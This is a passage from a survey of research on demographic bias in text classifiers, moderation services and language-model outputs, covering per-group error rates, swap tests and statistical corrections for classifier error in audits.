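When asked about holiday plans, Gemma 3 in the role of a cis man described a small family gathering. In the role of a gay man, it complained about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Conversations with doctors focused disproportionately on hormones, transition and sexual health when the patient was queer, but covered a wider range of complaints for other patients. Ghosal and colleagues compare this with "trans broken arm syndrome", in which real doctors ask transgender patients about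 their gender when it is irrelevant to the problem. In recommendation letters, however, the topics were much the same for all three groups, so a model can mention an identity without making it the subject.

Naming a majority identity also introduced stereotypes. In chats with friends, the words that most distinguished Qwen3.5's straight and cis characters included "electrician", "plumbing" and "sports".

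The researchers also removed all identity terms and tested how easily the identity could still be recognised. A simple classifier based on word counts correctly identified 73% to 94% of the responses for queer characters, usually a higher share than for the other groups. Part of that difference may come from the number of examples, since the queer group had 20 of the 32 identity phrases and a classifier trained on unequal groups tends to favour the largest.

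People recognised the queer characters less consistently. Three annotators who identified as LGBTQ+ rated each of 204 texts from Gemma 3 and 204 from Llama 3.3, half of them about queer characters. Ghosal and colleagues used these ratings to estimate that, without the identity terms, 38% of Gemma 3's texts about queer characters and 74% of Llama 3.3's contained a clear sign of the character's identity. These estimates count "undecided" as a guess of "queer". Counting it as "not queer" gives 37% and 70%.

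### Stories from prompts that mention no group

Naming an identity in a prompt may lead a model to write about that identity. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, avoids this by using prompts that ask for short stories about Americans without specifying race, gender or sexuality. The study collected 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 from five models, including ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

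Half of the prompts involved a difference in power, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. The researchers trained a model to extract names and gendered words from the stories. On 4,600 test stories, at least 98% of the names and genders it extracted were correct, and it found 99.3% of the names and 97.0% of the gender references. They estimated each character's race from the first name, mostly using Florida voter records. If 75% of the people called Sarah in those records are White, a character called Sarah adds 0.75 to the count of White characters.

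In the stories about school, characters named Maria were the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. Characters named Sarah were the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times. Shieh and colleagues report some ratios above 1,000 for other groups, but these ratios become very large when a group almost never appears in the leading role.

These figures concern a character's role, which a topic classifier would miss because the story is about school whether Maria is the tutor or the pupil. Names did not identify some groups, so the researchers searched for explicit terms and read the results. They found gay or transgender characters in only 12 of about 150,000 stories about work. Across the collection, such characters appeared most often in stories of displacement and homelessness after coming out. "Native American" appeared 109 times, 68 of them as part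 of a historical topic that students were studying. Twelve of 13 Inuit characters were sick patients.

The prompts supplied some of these subjects. A request for a story about a doctor who treats a patient in need will produce a sick patient, and a request for a social worker who handles crises will produce a crisis. The models determined which group the patient or the person in crisis belonged to. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories involved a couple other than a man and a woman, so the models seldom mentioned sexual minorities except in stories about people in trouble.

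### What women and men ask ChatGPT

An auditor can group chatbot conversations by who wrote the text. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic, using an automated system that kept the messages private. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations, and nearly 80% of them fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

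The researchers inferred gender from users' first names. They used American Social Security data and the World Gender Name Registry, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a repost of a news article. AI Humanist's *More personal, less professional* says they left out names of ambiguous gender. That should reduce errors, but it also excludes everyone with such a name from the results, probably including many Chinese users.

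Quartz reported that users with typically female names were more likely to use ChatGPT for writing and practical guidance. If each message has one topic, the other topics combined, including technical help and seeking information, must make up a larger share of messages from users with typically male names. But both groups use ChatGPT mostly for the same few purposes.

The mix of users and the mix of topics changed over the same period. Chatterji and colleagues, quoted by the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), report that around 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's release, but that by June 2025 feminine names were more common. Technical help fell from 12% of use in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, according to Quartz. A comparison that pooled all the years would draw a larger share of its men than of its women from the period when technical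 questions were common, and so would overstate the difference between women and men who use ChatGPT at the same time.

These differences are in what people ask for. In an older test, OpenAI examined whether the answers also change with the user's name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us* reports that stereotyped differences were rare. They were most common in open-ended creative tasks, reaching about 2% for storytelling with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and were generally less common in newer models. The effect is much weaker than in *Unequal Voices*, but a name is a weaker signal than an instruction to play a gay man, and OpenAI was looking for harmful stereotypes, not any change of topic.

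### Where the results agree

The designs differ in how they identify a group, what they count and what they compare it with:

| Study | How it identifies the group | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz and colleagues | Identity terms in the text | Topic labels from a classifier | None |
| Girrbach and colleagues, crime | Appearance in the image | Crime words in captions | The group's share of all images with a clear label |
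| Girrbach and colleagues, topics | Appearance in the image | Topics in machine-written descriptions | All described people |
| Udagawa and colleagues | Identity terms in a sentence | Single words and regard | Average of comparable groups |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Identity given in the prompt | Topics in model responses | Other identities in the same settings |
| Shieh and colleagues | Names, gendered words and a few explicit terms | Characters and their roles | US Census, or leading against dependent roles |
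| Chatterji and colleagues | The user's first name | Topics of messages | Users with names typical of the other gender |

The most consistent finding is an association between people from the Middle East and violence. People perceived as Middle Eastern appear unusually often with crime words, and weapons and the military are among the most distinctive topics for men in this group. In web text, "terrorist" and "bomb" are typical negative words for "Arab". Shieh and colleagues found ChatGPT 4 stories in which a student called Ahmed had to adjust because of his upbringing in a war-torn country. These results come from photographs, identity terms and names, so an error in any one method could not explain all of them. However, they are not fully independent, because LAION-400M and the sentences that Udagawa and colleagues studied both come from Common Crawl, and language models learn from similar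 web text. Some of the association also reflects reporting on actual wars.

Text that names a sexual or gender minority also tends to be about that identity and the problems that come with it. Discrimination is a top topic in image captions that contain the word "transgender", conflict over identity is unusually common when models play queer characters, and the few gay or transgender characters in the 2023 stories were often homeless. Sexual content dominates the captions that mention lesbians but is much less prominent in the model responses, where the prompts set an everyday scene and developers train models to avoid explicit material.

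The evidence for women is weaker. Entertainment is among the top three topics for "woman", "girl" and "female" in C4 but not for the male terms, and beauty is among the distinctive topics for Black and White women in LAION-400M. But the C4 lists have no rates, and the LAION-400M topics come from machine-written descriptions of how people look, where beauty is likely to come up. The ChatGPT results don't show which topics are attached to women, because a woman who asks for help with a letter is the author of the text but not necessarily its subject.

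Effect sizes cannot be ranked across studies. A lift of 3.1 for crime words, a 20% share of negative sentences and a Jensen–Shannon divergence are on different scales, and studies use the same group name for different groups. "White" means people who look white in one study, people whom a writer called white in another, and characters with names like Sarah in a third. To find out whether an association is stronger in captions than in model stories, a researcher would have to apply the same topic classifier and the same way of identifying groups to both.

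## How accurate are the classifiers, and for whom do they fail?

Using the same topic classifier on every collection would make audits comparable only if it worked about equally well on text about each group. Apparently, no one has published the accuracy of Google's topic labels separately for each identity group. Researchers have measured the overall accuracy of Google's labels and a few similar classifiers. They have also tested related software, mostly services that detect toxic or hateful text, separately for each group.

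### Overall accuracy

For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training datasets, human annotators labelled 500 Common Crawl pages using a list of 27 broad subjects. Google's service agreed with them on 77.5% of the pages, and a classifier trained largely on Google's labels, evidently a version of NVIDIA's, agreed on 77.9%. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the two seem roughly equally accurate. But the sample averages only about 19 pages per subject, too few to show how well either classifier recognises health pages, let alone health pages about elderly people.

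Researchers still rely on Google's labels. *State of AI* (2026), a study of how people use language models through the platform OpenRouter, took its topics from Google's classifyText and left out labels with a confidence below 0.5.

Accuracy can vary a lot between topics even when a classifier's scores are high. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) spot-checks a language model that labels paragraphs by economic topic. The researchers read ten paragraphs for each of 14 topics, all with a score above 0.9. The label was right for 78% of paragraphs overall, but the rate ranged from all ten paragraphs labelled as wages to only three of the ten labelled as financing conditions. With ten paragraphs, three correct labels are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%. Still, the weakest results were for topics that are broad or open to interpretation, and many sensitive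 topics are both.

Another approach is to compare how several services label the same material. *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* (Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2020) compares 13 website classification services using 4.4 million domains. The services' coverage ranged from under 1% of the domains to over 90%, and their labels were highly inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency arises because the services have different purposes. A web-filtering company may label YouTube as a drain on bandwidth, while a marketing company may label it as video sharing. In a separate experiment, people labelling domains by hand disagreed in 35.5% of cases, so some disagreement between services is probably unavoidable.

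*Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023) found similar results for the system Google uses to sort websites into advertising interests, which is a different product from classifyText. Google's system and the internet company Cloudflare assigned at least one topic in common to 57% of the sites both had categorised. The researchers considered this "quite accurate".

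*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses eleven language models to approximate the correct labels for a text, but models trained on similar text could all agree on a wrong label. In one of the tests, the models sort news articles into four subjects (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), so the test could not reveal whether they wrongly link a group with crime.

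### Six sensitive categories

Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, compared moderation services on categories closer to those an auditor would use. Their dataset, X-Sensitive, contains 8,000 posts from X, formerly Twitter. At least three people read each post, and it received a label if at least one of them said yes and nobody said no, even if others were unsure. About half the posts received at least one of six labels.

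The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last two rows are language models, one trained on part of the dataset and the other given only a few examples.

| System | Conflict and hate | Profanity | Sex | Drugs | Self-harm | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 64 | 89 | 81 | – | – | 53 |
| OpenAI moderation | 63 | – | 73 | – | 46 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 16 | – | 76 | – | 44 | – |
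| Llama 3 8B, trained on the data | 62 | 91 | 86 | 54 | 51 | 61 |
| GPT-4o, given examples | 63 | 86 | 82 | 61 | 42 | 65 |

None of the three ready-made services scores text for drugs, and only Perspective scores it for profanity. The services also define their categories differently from the X-Sensitive dataset, which lowers their measured performance. But even the model trained on X-Sensitive did much better on sex than on self-harm or drugs. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

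Because the scores differ by topic, equal lifts for two topics in an audit may not be equally trustworthy. A group's lift for sexual content would be more reliable than the same lift for self-harm, because the sexual content labels are fairly good and the self-harm labels are poor. Antypas and colleagues did not break the scores down by who the posts are about, so X-Sensitive doesn't show whether errors are more common for some groups than others.

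### The swap test

The simplest way to look for errors tied to a group is to change only the identity term in a text and compare the labels. If a classifier labels "The Muslim man parked outside the bank" as crime but not "The Christian man parked outside the bank", the identity term caused the difference.

In practice, an auditor needs many texts. Suppose a classifier labels two versions of each of 1,000 pages, which differ only in whether they say "Muslim" or "Christian". It labels 60 pages as crime in both versions, 25 only in the Muslim version and 5 only in the Christian version. It therefore labels 8.5% of the Muslim versions as crime and 6.5% of the Christian versions. Only the 30 pages whose label changed help show whether the gap is due to chance. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about once in 3,000 tries.

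Swap tests are limited because some swaps produce nonsense. If "Jewish" is replaced with "Christian" on a page about a synagogue, the classifier's output is weak evidence of how it handles real pages. Other swaps change the page's topic, so a different label can be correct. Changing "elderly" to "young" in exercise advice, for example, can remove the topic of ageing. The tests also detect only the effect of the swapped words, so a classifier could treat "gay" and "straight" alike but still misclassify pages about Pride marches.

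Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, tested a classifier that detects toxic text, meaning text rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They put identity terms into short template sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless. The classifier could score harmless statements such as "I'm gay" as toxic because of the identity term alone. Such terms often appear in abusive comments online, and the classifier had learned the connection from its training data.

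Google's language service had a similar problem with sentiment analysis. In October 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that the service gave negative scores to statements such as "I'm a homosexual" and "I'm a Jew", and Google apologised. Sentiment analysis is a separate function from topic classification, and the version involved is now nine years old.

### Wrongly flagged text in five moderation systems

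One of the broadest tests of error by identity group is *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* by Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), which measured how often five moderation systems flag text that should be allowed. The systems were Google's moderateText, Perspective (made by Google's sister company Jigsaw), OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt.

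The researchers used seven datasets. Four contain 543,859 short texts, including Dixon's templates but mostly online comments that people had already labelled as acceptable or not. The other three contain 23,722 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They labelled the plot summaries using age ratings, treating a summary of anything rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds as text that should not be flagged.

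The researchers linked texts to nine identity groups using existing identity labels where datasets had them. In other datasets, they searched for identity terms and slurs. For films and programmes, they used lists such as Wikipedia's categories.

Their measure, *speech suppression*, is a group's false positive rate divided by the rate for the whole dataset. For Google and Jigsaw, which return scores instead of yes-or-no flags, it is the group's median score on acceptable text divided by the overall median. OpenAI's figures are based on its flags. A value of 2 means twice the overall rate or score. In each cell below, the first figure is for short texts and the second for longer ones.

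| Text about | Google | Jigsaw | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 1.03 | 1.65 / 2.95 | 1.41 / 0.51 | 1.47 / 1.46 |
| Men | 0.83 / 1.58 | 0.98 / 1.22 | 1.59 / 5.05 | 1.33 / 1.49 | 1.35 / 2.96 |
| White people | 0.70 / 0.65 | 1.55 / 1.04 | 2.04 / 1.75 | 2.33 / 0.48 | 1.97 / 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 0.58 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.04 | 1.35 / 2.95 | 2.27 / 0.57 | 1.25 / 1.53 |
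| Christians | 1.18 / 1.41 | 0.71 / 0.88 | 1.23 / 1.51 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 0.93 / 1.13 |
| Non-Christian religions | 1.20 / 3.58 | 1.28 / 1.19 | 2.19 / 4.35 | 2.05 / 2.35 | 1.80 / 2.26 |
| Straight people | 0.67 / 0.82 | 1.24 / 0.89 | 1.01 / 1.98 | 1.02 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 0.70 / 1.23 | 1.58 / 0.93 | 1.35 / 1.64 | 1.42 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 1.32 |
| Disability | 1.00 / 1.31 | 1.16 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 2.88 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 1.28 |

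Text about non-Christian religions is the only kind with a value above 1 in every column for both sets of texts. For other groups, the pattern depends heavily on the system and the material. Llama Guard, for example, flagged acceptable comments about white people at more than twice the usual rate, but longer texts about them at half the usual rate. Comments that name white people are often about racism, which may explain the higher rate.

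The highest value in the table, 5.05 for men, looks more dramatic than the error rates behind it. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 72 of the 446 longer texts about men (16%), compared with about 3% of the longer texts overall. The film lists that the researchers used for men included films about kings, princes and brothers, and many of these plots probably involve fighting.

A film rated suitable for 13-year-olds can contain a shooting. Its summary counts as acceptable in this test because of the age rating, so a system that correctly recognises the violence is still marked wrong. For each system, the researchers read 50 longer texts that were wrongly flagged or high-scoring. Violence was the most common theme for all five systems, although 34 of Llama Guard's 50 texts fitted none of the themes.

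The difference between "should be allowed" and "is not on the topic" matters most for Google's results, which come closest to a test of topic labels. For each text, Proebsting and colleagues used the highest of Google's 16 attribute scores. On the longer texts, content about disability scored high for Health, and content about non-Christian religions scored high for Religion & Belief. A high religion score for a film about Buddhism is a correct topic label, but it adds to Google's speech suppression figure.

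The templates give a cleaner comparison because only the identity term varies. With terms for either Christians or non-Christian religions, Google's median score was 2.16 times the overall median. It was 1.65 times the overall median with disability terms and about 0.3 times with terms for men or women. So changing the identity term alone can change Google's highest score. The published figures for the templates don't show which attribute produced that score. If it was Religion & Belief, the score could be reasonable, since a phrase containing "Buddhist" relates to religion.

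OpenAI had trained its service on similar templates. The service wrongly flagged almost none of the templates for most groups, but its rate of wrong flags for LGBT terms was still 3.59 times the overall rate. The differences between groups remained on real comments and plots, so a good result on templates doesn't show that a classifier treats groups equally on other text.

### Hate speech detection in commercial services

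Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent more than five million requests to five commercial services during 2024. Google's moderation service had the highest false positive rate in all four of their datasets. It flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts as hateful, compared with 7% to 44% for Amazon's service. Of 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

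A stricter cut-off would reduce false positives, so the researchers also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on one. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. For each group, they calculated it on a mixture of texts about that group and texts drawn from the whole dataset. These are the results for ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements:

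| Texts about | Google | OpenAI | Amazon | Perspective | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76% | 82% | 86% | 90% | 71% |
| Asian people | 75% | 86% | 80% | 85% | 65% |
| Latino people | 73% | 86% | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Black people | 66% | 87% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 57% | 86% | 69% | 73% | 49% |
| Muslims | 50% | 85% | 75% | 86% | 61% |
| Jewish people | 49% | 86% | 77% | 81% | 64% |
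| Disabled people | 41% | 93% | 80% | 82% | 68% |

Google's service did no better than guessing for three of the eight groups but fairly well for Asian people and women. OpenAI's did about equally well for all eight, so an auditor couldn't use its results to judge Google's.

Comparisons like this can mislead if texts about one group are harder to judge than texts about another. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also ran swap tests, using about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts. They replaced terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority. LGBTQIA+ terms raised hate scores in every service and dataset, and "gay" had a particularly strong effect, raising them by 0.24 on average. The largest overall effect was in Amazon's service, for Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences. But terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than terms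 for white people.

In the group comparison, Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims. The swap tests alone would have missed this problem, because changing the identity term made little difference to the service's scores. The researchers suggest that other words common in texts about Muslims, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors.

The researchers hid words one at a time or in combination to see how each affected the score. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. The researchers also read a sample of the errors from all five services. Of Google's sampled false positives, 35% were descriptive statements, and another 18% were neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged only because they contained an identity term.

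Every service also missed a lot of hateful text that avoided slurs and obvious identity terms. Perspective, for example, missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) tested how language models judge slurs used by members of the group they target. They built a dataset from 109 templates in which writers use LGBTQ+ slurs without contempt. Gender-queer annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if the writer belonged to the group, and whether it would be if the writer didn't.

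The five language models tested tended to mark acceptable uses of slurs as harmful. They did worst when the text contained signs that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, with F1 scores of 0.24 or lower. This matters most for audits that group texts by author. If a classifier treats a slur as evidence of sexual or abusive content regardless of who uses it, queer writers will appear to write more of that content than they do.

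### Detecting bias against a group

Some auditors ask a model whether a text is biased rather than classify its topic. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 English datasets into a test with 46,781 texts. A model had to decide whether each text was biased and, if so, which of nine characteristics the bias concerned, such as religion, age or nationality.

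When Llama 3.1 8B was given instructions but no examples, the share of bias it missed differed by 60 percentage points between the characteristics with the highest and lowest miss rates. Five worked examples reduced this gap to 26 points, and some smaller models trained specifically for the task had gaps of about 20. Models were consistently worse at detecting bias based on nationality and physical appearance. Most also had trouble with texts that targeted two characteristics at once, such as gender and race.

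The gaps are between characteristics, so they could show that a model finds bias about religion more easily than bias about age, but not whether it is equally accurate on text about Muslims and text about Christians. Many of the models also flagged unbiased text as biased. Llama 3.1 70B, given ten examples, missed only 5% of the biased texts but flagged 56% of the unbiased ones.

### Why errors differ between groups

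Skewed training examples are the best-supported cause. In one hate speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for minority groups were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on such data could get most of those sentences right by treating the identity term as evidence of hate. A few authors can also have a large influence on a dataset. Hartmann and colleagues cite an older collection in which one person had written 90% of the racist tweets.

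The people who label the examples also disagree. In X-Sensitive, younger and non-binary annotators were more likely to call a post sensitive, and agreement among all annotators was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha. Some apparent classifier errors are errors in the labels. Hartmann and colleagues read texts that the services had supposedly flagged by mistake and judged between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, to be hateful.

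Dialect, like an identity term, can shift a classifier towards one label. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Sap and others that found hate labels more strongly associated with features of African-American English than with features of white Americans' English. A topic classifier trained mostly on standard English might instead be less accurate on the dialect, with errors scattered across labels.

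The evidence on whether classifiers do worse on short texts is mixed. All the services in *Lost in Moderation* did relatively well on the dataset with longer comments, as one would expect if identity terms have a greater effect in short texts, where each word counts for more. But when Proebsting and colleagues controlled for the kind of text and the groups it mentions, longer texts were more likely to be wrongly flagged, or had higher scores, in every system except Llama Guard.

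Nearly all of these tests use English. Earlier studies that Hartmann and colleagues review, including work on Hindi and Arabic, often found that classifiers performed worse in other languages. This would affect text about some groups more than others.

A provider can change its model without telling customers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not document which model their services used or when they updated it. The researchers repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but an audit that runs for a year might not. If an auditor labels text about one group in January and text about another in June, an update in between could make the two groups' results differ.

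### What carries over to topic labels

Most of this evidence concerns toxicity, hate or whether text should be allowed. Google's moderation service ranged from worse than chance to fairly good within a single dataset, so an auditor can safely infer that overall accuracy doesn't rule out large differences between groups. An auditor can also safely assume that results for one provider don't apply to another.

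Topic classifiers probably make these errors for the same reason toxicity classifiers do. Both learn from labelled examples and can use an identity term as a shortcut. If most training pages that contain "lesbian" are pornographic, a classifier may learn to label other pages with the word as adult content. The captions in LAION-400M suggest that web text can be skewed in this way.

The size of the effect is untested, but there is reason to expect it to be smaller for many topics than for hate speech. Hate speech is hostility towards a group, so an identity term is useful evidence that a text might be hateful, but much weaker evidence that a page is about banking or sport. Whole web pages also contain many other clues to their topic, which short comments often lack. The risk is probably greatest for topics strongly associated with particular groups in the training data, such as religion, illness,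 sex and crime.

An auditor also cannot assume that a classifier's errors on one topic will run in the same direction on another. A service that overestimates hate in text about Jewish people might identify health content accurately in the same text, or might miss health pages because it labels them as religion. Terms for Latino people lowered hate scores in most of Hartmann's swap tests, but those tests do not show whether the terms would lower or raise a score for crime.

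NVIDIA's classifier is free to run, so a researcher could test it directly at fairly low cost by swapping identity terms in a few thousand web pages and publishing how often each topic label changes. To catch errors that the swap test misses, people would also have to label a sample of unaltered pages about each group, which would take longer.

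## How far can classifier error distort a comparison, and can it be corrected?

A classifier that is right 96% of the time can make one group appear to have more than twice another group's rate of illness when the true rates are identical. The share of a group's texts that it labels with a topic is made up of correct labels and false positives:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

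Suppose exactly 5% of the texts about group A and 5% of the texts about group B concern illness. The classifier's sensitivity is 80% for both. Its false positive rate is 10% for texts about A and 2% for texts about B, perhaps because it learned to treat A's name as a sign of illness. The auditor will see:

- Group A: 5% × 80% + 95% × 10% = 13.5%
- Group B: 5% × 80% + 95% × 2% = 5.9%

Illness seems to be 2.3 times as common in texts about A. If those texts make up an eighth of the total, the classifier still labels about 96% of all texts correctly, so its published accuracy would not reveal the problem.

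False positives cause most of the distortion here because 95% of the texts are off the topic. They add 9.5 percentage points to A's measured rate, while missed texts remove only one. A gap in sensitivity would distort the comparison less. If sensitivity were 90% for A and 70% for B, with a false positive rate of 2% for both, the apparent ratio would be only 1.2.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found a similar pattern in a study of whether language models invent facts about things that don't exist. The study compared six kinds of prompt. The software that checked the answers had an overall F1 of 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt. With 48 answers per prompt, some of that spread could be due to chance. In a larger set of matched answers, the software found 9.3 percentage points more invented claims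 after one prompt than after another. The reference labels showed a gap of 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Those labels came from another language model, so they could also be wrong.

### Working backwards to the true rate

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

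This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 5% for group A and (5.9% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 5% for group B, so the false difference disappears.

Now suppose the auditor measures the errors on a mixed sample of texts, an eighth of them about A, and finds an overall false positive rate of 3%. Correcting both groups' rates with that figure gives 13.6% for A and 3.8% for B. The apparent ratio grows from 2.3 to 3.6 because subtracting 3 points from both rates removes half of B's but less than a quarter of A's. This correction is worse than none, so an auditor has to measure the errors separately within each group.

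The same thing happens when researchers use one language model to grade the answers of two others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated such comparisons and applied the same correction to both models. When the grader was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. In a test with real biology questions, the shared correction led to the wrong model being rated more accurate, with high confidence.

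Researchers still sometimes have to assume that a classifier's error rates are the same across the groups they compare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used software to detect when two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. The researchers measured the software's error rates on pairs that included an AI review and assumed the same rates held for pairs of human reviews, which they called "a plausible but untested assumption".

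Corrections can be large for sensitive topics. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) looked for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police incident logs. After people reviewed a sample of the labels, the estimated share of incidents involving substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%, and the share involving mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%. Mental ill health was therefore estimated to be 4.6 times as common as substance misuse, up from 2.3 times before the review.

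### How equal errors hide a real difference

If the error rates are the same for both groups, they shrink a real difference instead of creating a false one. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI systems that design drugs, derives the size of the effect:

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5. The ratio suffers more, especially for rare topics. In each row below, the topic is truly three times as common in texts about A:

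| True rate, A | True rate, B | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 16.3% | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.15% | 0.05% | 5.11% | 5.04% | 1.01 |

In the second row, more than 90% of the labelled texts about B are false positives, so the measured rate mostly reflects classifier error. False differences between groups also arise most easily when the topic is rare. If the true rate is 0.5% for both groups, but the false positive rate is 2% for one and 1% for the other, the apparent ratio is 1.7.

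A stricter confidence cut-off can help with rare topics. If it lowers the sensitivity to 50% but also lowers the false positive rate to 0.1%, the observed ratio in the second row rises from 1.1 to 2.4, even though the classifier misses half the texts on the topic.

Collecting more texts would not correct the estimate. A larger collection reduces chance variation but leaves the classifier's error rates unchanged, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong rate. With a million texts about group A, the usual 95% interval around the observed 13.5% is about ±0.07 points, and the true rate of 5% is far outside it.

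### Combining machine labels with human labels

To measure errors within each group, the auditor needs people to label a random sample of that group's texts. A sample of difficult texts is useful for finding faults but gives misleading error rates. In Crayton's data, positive labels for one kind of prompt were right 67% of the time in a deliberately difficult sample and 96% of the time in a balanced one.

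Once these labels exist, there are better ways to use them than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and false positives. For the share of a group's texts on a topic, the estimate is

machine rate in all texts − (machine rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

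Suppose the classifier labels 13.5% of all texts about A as concerning illness. People then read a random 1,000 of them and find 54 about illness, where the classifier had labelled 140. The classifier's rate was 8.6 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the whole group is 4.9%. The 95% interval around it is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the machine labels ÷ N),

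where an error is the machine label minus the human label, each counted as 0 or 1. There are n texts in the human-labelled sample and N others. When N is very large, the width depends almost entirely on the errors in the sample.

The method works for any pattern of errors, but it assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample of the same population and that the classifier was not trained on them. The auditor applies it to each group separately and compares the results. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this in a study of whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed shape, which is statistically the same question as whether a topic is more common with one group. Treating the predictions as correct exaggerated the odds ratio. The method needed 316 verified labels to detect the association, compared with 799 without the predictions. In a gene study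 the reduction was smaller, from 900 labels to 764.

*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the auditor sample some texts more heavily than others. A model first predicts the human label of every text, partly from the machine label. Each text then gets a corrected value:

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of being sampled

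Texts that nobody read keep their prediction. If a text had a 1% chance of being read, its prediction was 0.3 and the reader marked it as on the topic, its value is 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 0.01 = 70.3. The value is this large because the text also stands in for about 99 similar texts that nobody read, and the average over all texts is right. The auditor must know every text's chance of being read, and that chance can't be zero for any text.

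Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress that people had already sorted by topic. With GPT-3's labels, it reduced the typical error by 14% compared with using the human labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3 was given five examples. The gain is larger when the machine labels are more accurate. In a test on misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, combining its labels with 100 human labels gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points. Estimating the share of toxic texts from uncorrected machine labels gave an error of about 35 points.

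*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) starts with an example close to a topic audit. In a set of 448,000 comments on news sites, Google's Perspective was 92% accurate at detecting toxicity, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. In a statistical model that also included this disclosure, comments with more likes were slightly less toxic according to Perspective's labels, but the relationship was undetectable with human labels.

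They then compared four corrections on simulated data with 100 to 400 human labels. Only their own method, *maximum likelihood adjustment*, approached the right answer in all four scenarios as the data grew. It fits two models at once, one for how the true label depends on the group and one for how the machine label depends on the true label and the group. For texts without a human label, it includes both possible true labels, weighted by their probability. In the scenario that matches a biased topic audit, where errors in the outcome vary with a characteristic of the text, the method did much better than human labels alone only when the dataset was large. It also depends on the auditor having described the pattern of errors correctly, for example by allowing it to differ between groups.

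### How many human labels does each group need?

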